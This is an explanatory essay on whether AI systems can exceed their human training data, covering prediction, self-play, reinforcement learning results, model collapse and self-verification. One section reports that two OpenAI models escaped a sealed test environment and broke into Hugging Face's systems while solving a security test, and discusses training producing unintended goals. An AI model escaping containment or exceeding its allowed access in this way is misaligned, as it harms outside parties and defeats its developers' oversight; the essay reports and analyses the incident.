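The data-processing inequality matters more when the data leave a question open. The axioms of mathematics already settle everything that people can prove from them, much as the rules of Go settle best play. But all the text ever written might fail to settle the mass of an undiscovered particle, and then no amount of calculation would supply it, so someone would have to do an experiment. Zenil and colleagues distinguish computing further consequences of existing evidence from getting new evidence. New evidence can come from an instrument, without a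 human author. The inequality shows that a machine depends on contact with the world, which is a much weaker claim than that it depends on people to teach it.

### Predicting people and imitating them

A less formal version of the objection is that a model rewarded for matching human text has no need to become smarter than people.

Yudkowsky (2023) replies in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose someone picks the prime numbers 89 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "8,633 = 89 × 97". This is easy for the writer, who started with the primes, but a model that predicts the line from left to right is given 8,633 first and has to factor it. If the primes have hundreds of digits each, a computer can still multiply them in a moment, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from their product.

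Predicting ordinary text can also take more ability than writing it. A scientist writes the results section of a paper after seeing how the experiment turned out, while a model would have to foresee the result. Predicting exactly which slip a person will make takes a detailed understanding of that person, even though the person makes it without trying. The pretraining error keeps falling as predictions improve, so training continues to reward better predictions after the model has passed the human level. The pseudonymous writer janus, whom a commenter on Yudkowsky's post quotes, concluded that what a dataset can teach is limited by what all its texts together imply about the world, rather than by the ability of its most capable author.

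But rewarding an ability isn't enough to produce it. Training adjusts a model's weights in tiny steps, and if none of those steps brings the model closer to factoring large numbers, it may learn only that the missing primes are odd and roughly how long they should be. Another commenter objected that there was no reason to think existing designs could ever become such good predictors, given realistic limits on their size and data. Yudkowsky had already said that GPT obviously wouldn't factor large numbers. In the discussion under the post, he explained that he was answering people who thought that training on human text couldn't make a system smarter than the text. His argument succeeds against that view, but it doesn't show how far above the human level any real system will get.

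Finzi and colleagues provide some evidence that learning to predict data can produce an ability that the source of the data never used, but that the computing power needed can quickly become prohibitive. In one experiment, they generated sequences of symbols in which the chance of each next symbol depended on the one before, according to a table with eight rows. They showed the model only some of the rows, and it learned to estimate the missing ones from the sequence itself. The program that generated the sequences had the whole table, so it never needed to estimate anything. In a harder experiment, they hid some of the starting cells of a rule 30 cellular automaton, and the computing power needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

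Good prediction also doesn't guarantee good performance. A model that perfectly predicts a weak chess player's moves will play weakly if it simply plays the moves it predicts. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who acts out a person's mistakes without being equally prone to them. To be useful, the model has to stop imitating the person, and reinforcement learning is one way to train it to give the best answer it can find instead of the answer a person would probably have given.

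The label "next-word predictor", which critics sometimes use to dismiss language models, describes the task a model was trained on but little of what it learned to do. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, replies that people are, in the same sense, predictors of what they will sense next.

### What the "self" in self-improvement is

A human expert keeps learning on the job, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026) of the University of Sydney use this to argue against Altman's claim that the singularity has begun. They point to an incident in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The break-in did not change the models' weights, so the models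 learned nothing from it. Riemer and Peter accept that models now help to generate training data and write code for the software around them. But no model edits its own weights as it runs, and humans start every training run.

This is a good reason to deny that today's models improve themselves in the most literal sense, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require that. Good's machine designs other machines, and it could stay the same while its successors got better. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts both building an entirely new system and an AI's changes to its own files as recursive self-improvement. Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected improvement to come from many systems that automate parts of AI research, rather than from a single agent that rewrites itself.

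Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar distinction in October 2025. He said that "self-improving AI" had not yet arrived, but there was already "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy" (quoted by Béchard in *Scientific American*).

If the improvement happens through successors, it is less obvious what is improving itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. The answer depends on where one draws the boundary. A single set of weights doesn't improve itself. A model combined with its notes and surrounding programs can improve a little during use by rewriting those notes and programs. An AI company can improve itself a great deal, but that self includes its human staff.

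Who, or what, decides whether a new model is better than the old one matters much more than who starts the training run. Humans start every run, but this takes very little time, and a company could let software do it. Salvaggio compares a fully closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the feedback becomes only noise. He argues that some signal has to replace human judgment to avoid this.

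Zenil and colleagues give a simple mathematical reason for this. Let Q be the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs, and train a successor, with probabilities R, to predict those outputs. The successor's average error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the unpredictability of the old model's outputs, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q. It is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. If the old model answers 70% of questions correctly, the copy does too.

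Suppose instead that a program checks the answers and passes only the correct ones to the successor. The target is no longer Q, and the successor can do better than 70%. The old model still writes every training example, but the program determines which ones are correct. Zenil and colleagues point out that the rules of Go and chess provide the same kind of check in self-play. They conclude that a system could run without human labor as long as something outside it, such as a proof checker or an experiment, can show when it is wrong.

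Self-improvement works well when the test is fixed. General self-improvement is harder because a system that moves into new fields needs new ways to tell good work from bad. If it creates those tests itself, its scores may rise only because its outputs agree with each other more often.

### Goals that nobody intended

In Riemer and Peter's account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave the models a security test, and the models found security holes that helped them solve it. Riemer and Peter reject the description of the models as having "gone rogue", a phrase people often use when an AI does something its developers didn't want, as if it had broken free of its training.

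Training can directly produce unintended behavior of this kind. A parent who pays a child for a tidy bedroom may unintentionally encourage the child to push everything under the bed. Similarly, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, including methods that the developers would have forbidden if they had thought of them. A habit can also work well throughout training and then do harm in a new situation. The chess program that aims at captures would look fine as long as its opponents kept leaving pieces undefended.

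An AI with unintended goals is independent of what its developers wanted, but it is still a product of how they trained it. An unintended goal also doesn't show that the system has become more intelligent, since even a very simple program can be given a badly chosen score to maximize.

Riemer and Peter also say that these systems have no goals except the ones people give them. This is true of the explicit instruction, which the software around an agent has to feed back to the model at every step. It doesn't fully explain the break-in, because an instruction to solve a security test doesn't specify how far to go in solving it. How far a model goes depends largely on the tendencies that training left in its weights, which developers can't discover by rereading the instruction. Riemer and Peter worry that using the word "rogue" shifts blame from OpenAI's engineering to the technology. Their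 worry is reasonable, because OpenAI trained the models and built the test environment that failed to contain them.

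## How a system can outperform the human examples it learned from

A system can outperform the people it learned from in at least four ways. It can average out their mistakes, look ahead to find better moves than they would have played, learn from its own answers that pass a check, or set itself new problems. Each method requires something different from outside the system, and that largely determines how far the method can go.

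### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose three chess players each choose a bad move 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They vote on every move, and the vote is wrong when at least two of them are. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³ = 0.008. So the vote is wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as any one player. With five such players, it would be wrong 5.8% of the time. But if the players all make the same mistakes, the vote's error rate stays at 20%.

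A model trained on many people's games can hold a vote like this without anyone organizing it, because the probability it gives each move roughly matches the share of players who would make that move. But it gains nothing from the vote if it then picks moves at random in those proportions. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can't do better than the best player in its data, at least if every player contributes equally to every position. Its expected result is the average of the players' results, which can't exceed the best player's.

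The improvement comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the model favors its most probable choice. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to 1. If three moves have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.5 changes them to 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always plays the most probable move.

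Zhang and colleagues tested this with about a billion games from the chess site Lichess. They trained three models, each only on games by players rated up to a set limit: 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models saw each game as a line of text, without a board, rules or ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1,000 and 1,300 both played at around 1,500. On a rating scale like this one, a player rated 500 points higher should score roughly 95% against the weaker player, so the first model was far better than anyone it had learned from. The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions, probably those where one blunder could have decided the game.

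The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues think the players in its training data were too much alike, and in the positions common enough to compare, their moves did vary less than those of weaker players. A player rated 1,000 may play like a 1,500-rated player who makes scattered mistakes, but players rated 1,500 fall short of 2,000 because they have the same gaps in their understanding.

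The proofs also apply to data from specialists. If one player is excellent in openings and another in endgames, and each plays randomly the rest of the time, a low-temperature model can play both phases well and beat both players. This matters for language models, which learn from chemists, lawyers and programmers. But someone in the training data must still know the right answer. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

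### Searching ahead

A player who looks ahead can find a move that nobody in the data would have made. AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go this way from the rules alone, without any human games. Its neural network took in a board position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. The weights started out random, and training then repeated these steps:

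1. In each position, the program explored many possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rated highly or that kept turning out well.
2. It played a move that the search favored, then did the same for the other side, until the game ended.
3. Training adjusted the network to match the search's preferences without searching, and to predict the eventual winner.
4. The improved network guided the next searches, which then found still better moves.

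Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The program searches 1,600 continuations and finds that the first move loses a large group of stones a few turns later, so only 200 of the continuations start with that move, while 1,300 start with the second and 100 with the third. Those shares, 12.5%, 81% and 6%, become the network's new training target. Next time the network will favor the second move immediately, and the search can start from there and look deeper.

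AlphaGo Zero trained its network to match judgments that it had refined by calculation, and the rules of Go decided who had won. As the network improved, these refined judgments stayed better than its own, so nothing limited the network to the level of human players. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind then extended the method to chess and Japanese chess in AlphaZero, which, as Zhang and colleagues note, far surpassed the best earlier chess engines.

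Those results came from games against strong, conventional opponents. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that also learned by self-play. Their program won more than nine games in ten, although ordinary amateurs could beat it. It built up positions in which KataGo failed to detect that a large ring of its own stones was about to be captured, and a strong amateur later learned to win the same way. KataGo was probably vulnerable because self-play trains a program on the positions it tends to reach, and KataGo rarely reached these. It was still much better than any human at normal Go.

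### Rewarding answers that pass a check

AlphaGo Zero could look ahead because the rules of Go determine exactly what each move leads to. Most subjects people write about have no such rules. But reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only a program that can check a finished answer, as is often possible in mathematics and coding.

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as the standard method. The model writes several answers to one problem, and a checker scores each 1 or 0. Each answer's weight is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are.

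If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes every word of the correct answers somewhat more likely and every word of the wrong ones somewhat less likely, in proportion to these weights. The same sum for other groups gives:

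| Correct answers out of 8 | Weight of each correct answer | Weight of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large weight, so the method can quickly strengthen an approach that the model seldom tries. But if all eight answers are wrong, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem until it happens to get an answer right.

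In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported applying this method directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes the two rewards that DeepSeek used in this line of work, one for a correct final answer and one for the required format. Neither graded the reasoning itself. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from about 16% to over 70% on problems from the AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for high-school students. It also began to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and went back to try other approaches. Nobody had programmed it to do this or shown it examples at that stage, though its pretraining text contained many examples of people checking their work.

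### Setting its own problems

DeepSeek still needed a supply of problems with known answers. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system that makes its own. A language model writes a short computer program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The computer rejects programs that don't run, are unsafe, or give different results each time. Each remaining program and its input form a problem with a known answer, even if no person has ever seen it.

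The same model then tries to solve three types of problems: predicting a program's output from its input, finding an input that would produce a given output, and working out a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. It earns a reward for solving problems and another for proposing problems that it solves only some of the time. It earns nothing for proposing problems that are too easy or impossible, so the difficulty should rise as the model improves.

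R-Zero, another system from 2025, trains two copies of a model, one to pose mathematics questions and one to answer them. It has no program to check the answers, so it treats the most frequent answer to each question as correct. This is majority voting again, and it has the same weakness. The developers reported that as the questions got harder, a growing share of the answers treated as correct were wrong.

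The word "zero" is somewhat misleading in both names. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, but these two systems start from language models already trained on a huge amount of human writing. Their further training uses no human-written problems.

Two leading reinforcement learning researchers, Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, make the best-known case for taking this much further. In a 2019 essay, summarized in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Sutton argued that the biggest advances in AI come from machines that learn for themselves with massive computing power, rather than from building in human insight. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton credit human data with making language models very general and predict that the next generation of agents "will acquire superhuman capabilities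 by learning predominantly from experience".

AlphaGo Zero shows that a system can outperform human examples in at least one field. But Go has exact rules, a clear winner and practice games that are easy to generate, and the search improved play even when the network started out random. The argument that language models can do the same depends on their reinforcement learning doing what self-play did in Go, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

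### New ability or better reliability

If a model's score rises from 10% to 40% after training, it might have learned to solve new problems, or it might have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The average score can't distinguish these cases, so researchers give the model many tries at each problem, both before and after training, and count a problem as solved if any try succeeds.

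If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one try, its chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that is right only 1% of the time therefore has a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.92, of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries. A model that is right 90% of the time is far more likely to succeed if each gets one try, but only slightly more likely if each gets 256.

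Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. With one try, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better. With tens or hundreds of tries, the base models (the same models before that training) consistently caught up and usually went ahead. In one experiment they saved copies of a model with 7 billion weights as its training went on and tested them on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

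| Training steps | Solved in one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score on a single try but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

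A base model that gets hundreds of tries could also reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest problems it could solve. In an easier set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 that were still very hard, and for 24 of them at least one answer was properly reasoned. The results were similar in coding, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because an answer has to pass a set of tests. They also found that the base model already assigned a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that this training, as currently done, makes existing ability more reliable but adds no new ways of reasoning.

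Their explanation is that there are vastly more possible texts than possible Go moves, so a model that started from random weights would almost never produce a correct answer and would have nothing to learn from. Pretraining on human text solves that problem, but it also makes nearly everything the model tries resemble what people have written. Attempts that differ greatly from human writing are mostly nonsense, and training makes them rarer. Training on a stronger model's answers did widen the range of problems a model could solve, but this requires a stronger model to exist already.

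The result depends on how many tries count as realistic. Yue and colleagues admit that with an astronomical number of tries, even random text would contain the right answer, so whether a model can solve a problem at all means little without a limit. They used up to 1,024 tries. A base model that is right 1% of the time also needs a checker to pick out its right answers, since majority voting would usually choose a wrong one. Raising 1% to 90% is therefore a big practical improvement, even if it adds nothing by this test.

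### How reliability can become new ability

The distinction between reliability and ability weakens when a task has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a five-step problem in which every step has to be right. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. At 70% per step, it solves the problem 16.8% of the time.

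The first model would solve the problem within 128 tries about 27% of the time, so they are too strict in treating it as unable to. A longer task is a better example. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, so even 256 tries would almost certainly fail. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. Training would have improved the model only at steps it could already do, but the model could now often complete a task that had been practically impossible.

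Wang and colleagues tested this with made-up algebraic systems to rule out memorized answers. They trained models only on single operations and then gave them problems with two to five operations. The success rate on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps.

This assumes that a model can already put the steps together, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning can teach that. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of letters. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then taught it to handle new combinations, including longer ones. The skill also carried over to a different task whose basic steps the model already knew. Training the model to predict the same data as text had none of these effects.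 Yuan and colleagues also report that practice on single functions alone did not teach the model to combine them. In a blog post about the work, they argue that findings like Yue's hold only on tasks where the base model already does well given many tries, which leaves little for training to add.

*OMEGA* (2025) reports less encouraging results. Models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both, and their scores stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of strategy. The results in *Select and Improve* (2026) fall in between. Reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from chaining two parts of a problem to chaining three to five, but only if the model had first seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples it didn't improve, even though it could do each part separately.

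Most of this fits the zero row of the GRPO table. Training can make a model combine two skills more often, and then build on that, only if the model already combines them successfully some of the time. Otherwise there is nothing to reward. The models in Wang's experiment may have succeeded after practicing only single steps because they had already learned to chain steps in pretraining, though the experiment doesn't show this.

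The clearest evidence of a new method comes from an artificial puzzle. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one step at a time. The rules might let it replace "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", so it could turn "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model only for reaching the right final letter within a fixed length. On the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries.

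Because Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the rules, they could check every step. The model had found valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", that had never appeared as single steps in its pretraining, and it reused them on later problems. Another method, which trained the model to imitate its own successful answers, found fewer shortcuts and many more invalid steps because it copied everything in a successful answer, including the mistakes. Reinforcement learning also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so a step that often appears in failures becomes less likely.

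The hard problems, however, were hard because their step-by-step solutions were too long for the length limit. The base model may have been capable of solving them but run out of room. Even so, the shortcuts were new and correct. The same researchers found a similar effect in an ordinary language model with 4 billion weights that learned to simplify logic circuits.

### The newest results on ordinary models

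Running out of room also explains a lot about the scores of ordinary language models. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models on physics and mathematics with the same models before reinforcement learning, and split each change in score into three parts. The first comes from finishing more often before the length limit, the second from being right more often when the model does finish, and the third from solving problems that the earlier model finished but got wrong in all eight tries, minus any that only the earlier model solved.

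When the length limit was tight, most of the change came from the trained model finishing more of its answers. If the earlier model already had enough room to finish, the trained model mainly got answers right more often. Newly solved problems never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of them, about five, held up after further sampling or reading.

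This casts some doubt on ProRL, a 2025 project that Abdulsalam and colleagues cite as evidence for the opposite view. Its developers argued that much longer reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model can't solve even in many tries. Yang's 20 models included a later ProRL model, and when it was tested on physics with the length limit used in its training, its whole gain came from finishing within that limit. But Yang's test allowed only eight tries and had few problems outside mathematics and physics. All 20 models had also started from ones that already reasoned at length, after learning from stronger models, so reinforcement learning may have had less left to add.

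Another experiment measured how little the training changes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model answer 120 AIME problems. Wherever the trained model's top choice for the next word or part of a word differed from the base model's choice, they used the trained model's. Replacing about 4% of the choices in this way recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%.

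Training that changes only a few choices can still teach a lot, just as a chess player who changed one move in 25 could become far stronger if those moves decided the games. The experiment shows that the base model could do most of the work once something else made a few important choices. The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 tries, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, probably because it kept more of the base model's variety.

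Yue and colleagues suggested that models might learn more if they could act, see the result and try again, which is close to what Silver and Sutton have in mind. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* Their model answered questions by searching a set of documents. Some questions needed two searches in a row, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. With 64 tries per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 two-search questions and the base model solved 77. The trained model solved five that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a difference that could easily be chance. On mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, both models solved 84 of 100 questions.

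The contrast was sharper with a third model, which learned by imitating expert solutions to the same training problems and solved only 73 of the two-search questions. The model trained by reinforcement solved nine questions that the third model couldn't, and failed on only one that the third model solved. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the model exploring for itself instead of copying. The result supports Silver and Sutton's preference for experience over human examples, but not yet their prediction of superhuman ability.

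New strategies also aren't always good ones. In a controlled experiment, *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could teach a strategy that was correct on the training problems but failed when the problems changed. KataGo's weakness is similar, since its method also worked in training but failed elsewhere.

So far, reinforcement learning seems mostly to make ordinary language models better at using what they already know. It can add something new when a model already succeeds occasionally or can combine steps it knows into longer solutions. The length of training may matter a great deal. In the letter puzzle, the shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 rounds of training, whereas Yue's longest run in the table lasted 450 steps. The two setups are too different to compare directly, but a short run could miss an ability that appears late.

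Model size may also matter. The largest models Yue and Yang compared had 32 billion weights, far fewer than the leading companies' biggest models have. Those companies could run Yue's test by giving a base model 1,024 tries at the hardest problems its trained successor solves.

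## What limits learning without new human data

Reinforcement learning still starts from a model trained on a huge amount of human writing, and the supply of that writing is limited. In 2022 the research group Epoch AI estimated that there were about 9 trillion words of high-quality text to train on. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, an essay from late 2023, reported that language models would reach this limit around 2026 if they kept growing at the same rate.

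In 2024 Epoch raised its estimate of the stock of usable human text to about 300 trillion tokens (pieces of text that average roughly three-quarters of a word), with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It had concluded that ordinary web text works well once filtered, and that a model can benefit from reading the same text several times. It expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, its second on 2 trillion and its third, little more than a year after the first, on 15 trillion. Epoch's central estimate is only 20 times the amount used for the third model.

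Developers now supplement human text by licensing private collections, paying experts to write problems and solutions, and having models reword existing text or write new text. While building its Kimi K2 model in 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI found that a model learned more facts from training once on each of ten rewordings of a text than from training ten times on the original. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) already described training on a mixture of human and machine-written text as standard practice.

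A model could also run out of new knowledge to learn before it runs out of text. The Understanding AI essay imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks and would learn little from another 180. Future models may learn as efficiently as she does, and then the shortage of text would hardly matter. But the essay predicts that on many tasks they would still level off around human performance, because they would have reached the limits of what people know. To get further, a model has to learn from something other than human text, and the easiest source to obtain is its own output.

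### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that AI models can undergo model collapse. They define this as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data, so that later models represent the original data less accurately.

A bell curve is enough to produce the effect. Start with the curve that describes people's heights, draw 100 heights from it at random, and fit a new curve to those 100 numbers. Then throw away the old curve and the old numbers, draw 100 heights from the new curve, and repeat. The usual measure of a curve's width is its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A sample's own mean always sits slightly closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the variance calculated from 100 numbers comes out 1% too small on average. After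 100 rounds, the expected variance is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37% of what it was. The center of the curve drifts too, because nothing pulls it back. With 10,000 heights in each round, the expected variance would still be 99% of the original.

Shumailov and colleagues correct the 1% error by dividing by 99 instead of 100. The expected variance then stays constant, but only because the variance grows very large in a few runs. In a typical run, it still shrinks to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1.

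Rare information is lost first. If one sentence in a million mentions an unusual disease, a sample of a million sentences has a 37% chance of omitting the disease, and a model that learns only from that sample can't recover that information.

Shumailov and colleagues then tested a small language model with 125 million weights. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it write an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and so on. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between, so lower is better. Perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original data. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, the models got only slightly worse.

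Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the effect of keeping old training data by training a series of small language models on simple children's stories. The error rose with every round when each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but it stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier data.

They also proved a version of this for linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new output replaces the old data, each round adds the same amount of error as the first. If the data accumulate, the output of round i makes up only 1/i of the dataset, so its noise moves the model 1/i as far and adds at most 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never passes π²/6, or about 1.64. Generating a larger dataset each round but still discarding the real data gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly without limit. In units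 of the first round's error, the totals are:

| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger datasets | Keep everything (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

AI companies in 2026 have no reason to delete their human text. They keep it, add to it and filter what they add, so their practice looks much more like the right-hand column than the left, although the leading companies publish little about their training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues didn't filter the machine-written stories at all, so their test was harsh in that respect. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) summarizes other work that found that adding fresh real data in each round also prevents collapse.

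Machine-generated data can still do harm when the original data is kept. In Gerstgrasser's tests on pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and the models stopped drawing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that a model trained on the accumulated mix of real and machine-generated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes collapse as highly sensitive to even small amounts of machine-generated data. But *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that very simple networks trained on each other's output will settle on well-structured data instead of degrading.

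Model collapse therefore looks avoidable, but making a model better than the one before also requires a way to separate good output from bad.

### When a model judges its own work

Without an outside checker, a model can grade its own answers, keep the ones it rates highly, and learn from them. This works only if the model is better at judging answers than at producing them, a difference called the verification gap. Song and colleagues measure the gap as the average score of the answers the model keeps minus the average score of all its answers.

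Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a question are correct, 40% contain mistakes that it detects when it checks them, and 20% contain mistakes that it misses. If it discards the answers with detected mistakes, 67% of the rest are correct (40 out of 60), so the gap in accuracy between its checked and unchecked answers is 27 percentage points. Training on the checked answers can raise the model's accuracy to 67%. But a third of its answers are still wrong, and because its checks miss all of those mistakes, another round of checking removes nothing and the gap is zero.

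Song and colleagues saw much the same in practice. They had models with 7 to 72 billion weights repeatedly grade and learn from their own answers to school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast in large models as in small ones. The models' answers also became less varied. After training, the models solved more problems than before when given a few tries, but fewer when given many, perhaps because they had rejected unusual but correct answers.

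Bigger models gained more from a single round of self-training, relative to how much room they had to improve. The smallest models, with around half a billion weights, mostly gained nothing. So scale can raise the level at which self-training stalls, but there is no sign in these experiments that it prevents the stall.

The gap also depends on the subject. Song and colleagues tested one family of models on trivia questions and on small sudoku puzzles with four rows and four columns:

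| Weights | Trivia answered correctly | Gain from self-checking | Sudokus solved | Gain from self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

A model that doesn't know who wrote a book usually can't tell whether its guess is right, so checking its own answer adds almost nothing. By contrast, anyone can check a finished Sudoku grid by looking for repeated numbers, but only the largest model did this well enough to benefit. A program a few lines long would have checked every grid perfectly, which is a good reason to use an outside checker wherever one exists.

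Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, qualify the result on trivia. They invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight models on ten wordings of each. The models consistently learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it, and in most of them the gap closed with more training. So a gap exists for facts that a model has half learned. It's less clear that self-training can use this gap, because they tested the models on prepared right and wrong answers, and a model may find its own wrong guesses much harder to reject. A model can also recognize only facts that were already in its training data.

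Facts that change were also a problem. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a new answer, the models gave that answer but still approved the old one. A model that checked its own facts could therefore approve two statements that can't both be true.

### Subjects that no program can check

Proofs and code suit this kind of training because they can be checked independently of the model. The check is somewhat less reliable for code than for proofs, because tests can miss bugs.

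No program can check a historian's explanation of why the Roman Empire fell. A model that grades such explanations has to rely on the same reading it used to write them. Business strategies eventually succeed or fail, but it may take years, each happens only once, and luck affects the result. In writing and art, models may well be better at judging work than producing it, and training could exploit that gap. Davidson and colleagues note that models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it. But people disagree about quality, so nobody can objectively measure how well a model judges.

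Developers have tried to get around this by breaking a judgment into parts. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, describes scoring answers against a rubric, or checklist, for each question. For a question about chest pain, the rubric might require the answer to recommend emergency care and ask about other symptoms. Another model checks off the items, and the total becomes the reward. On medical questions, this worked better than having that model give a single overall score. But a rubric contains only what its author thought to include, so a person or model has to know in advance what a good answer looks like.

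Moonshot AI had Kimi K2 judge its own answers to open-ended requests and kept retraining the judge on tasks that programs could check, hoping that better judgment on those tasks would carry over to the open-ended requests. This makes sense if good judgment is largely one skill, but learning to spot errors in proofs may not help much with judging poems.

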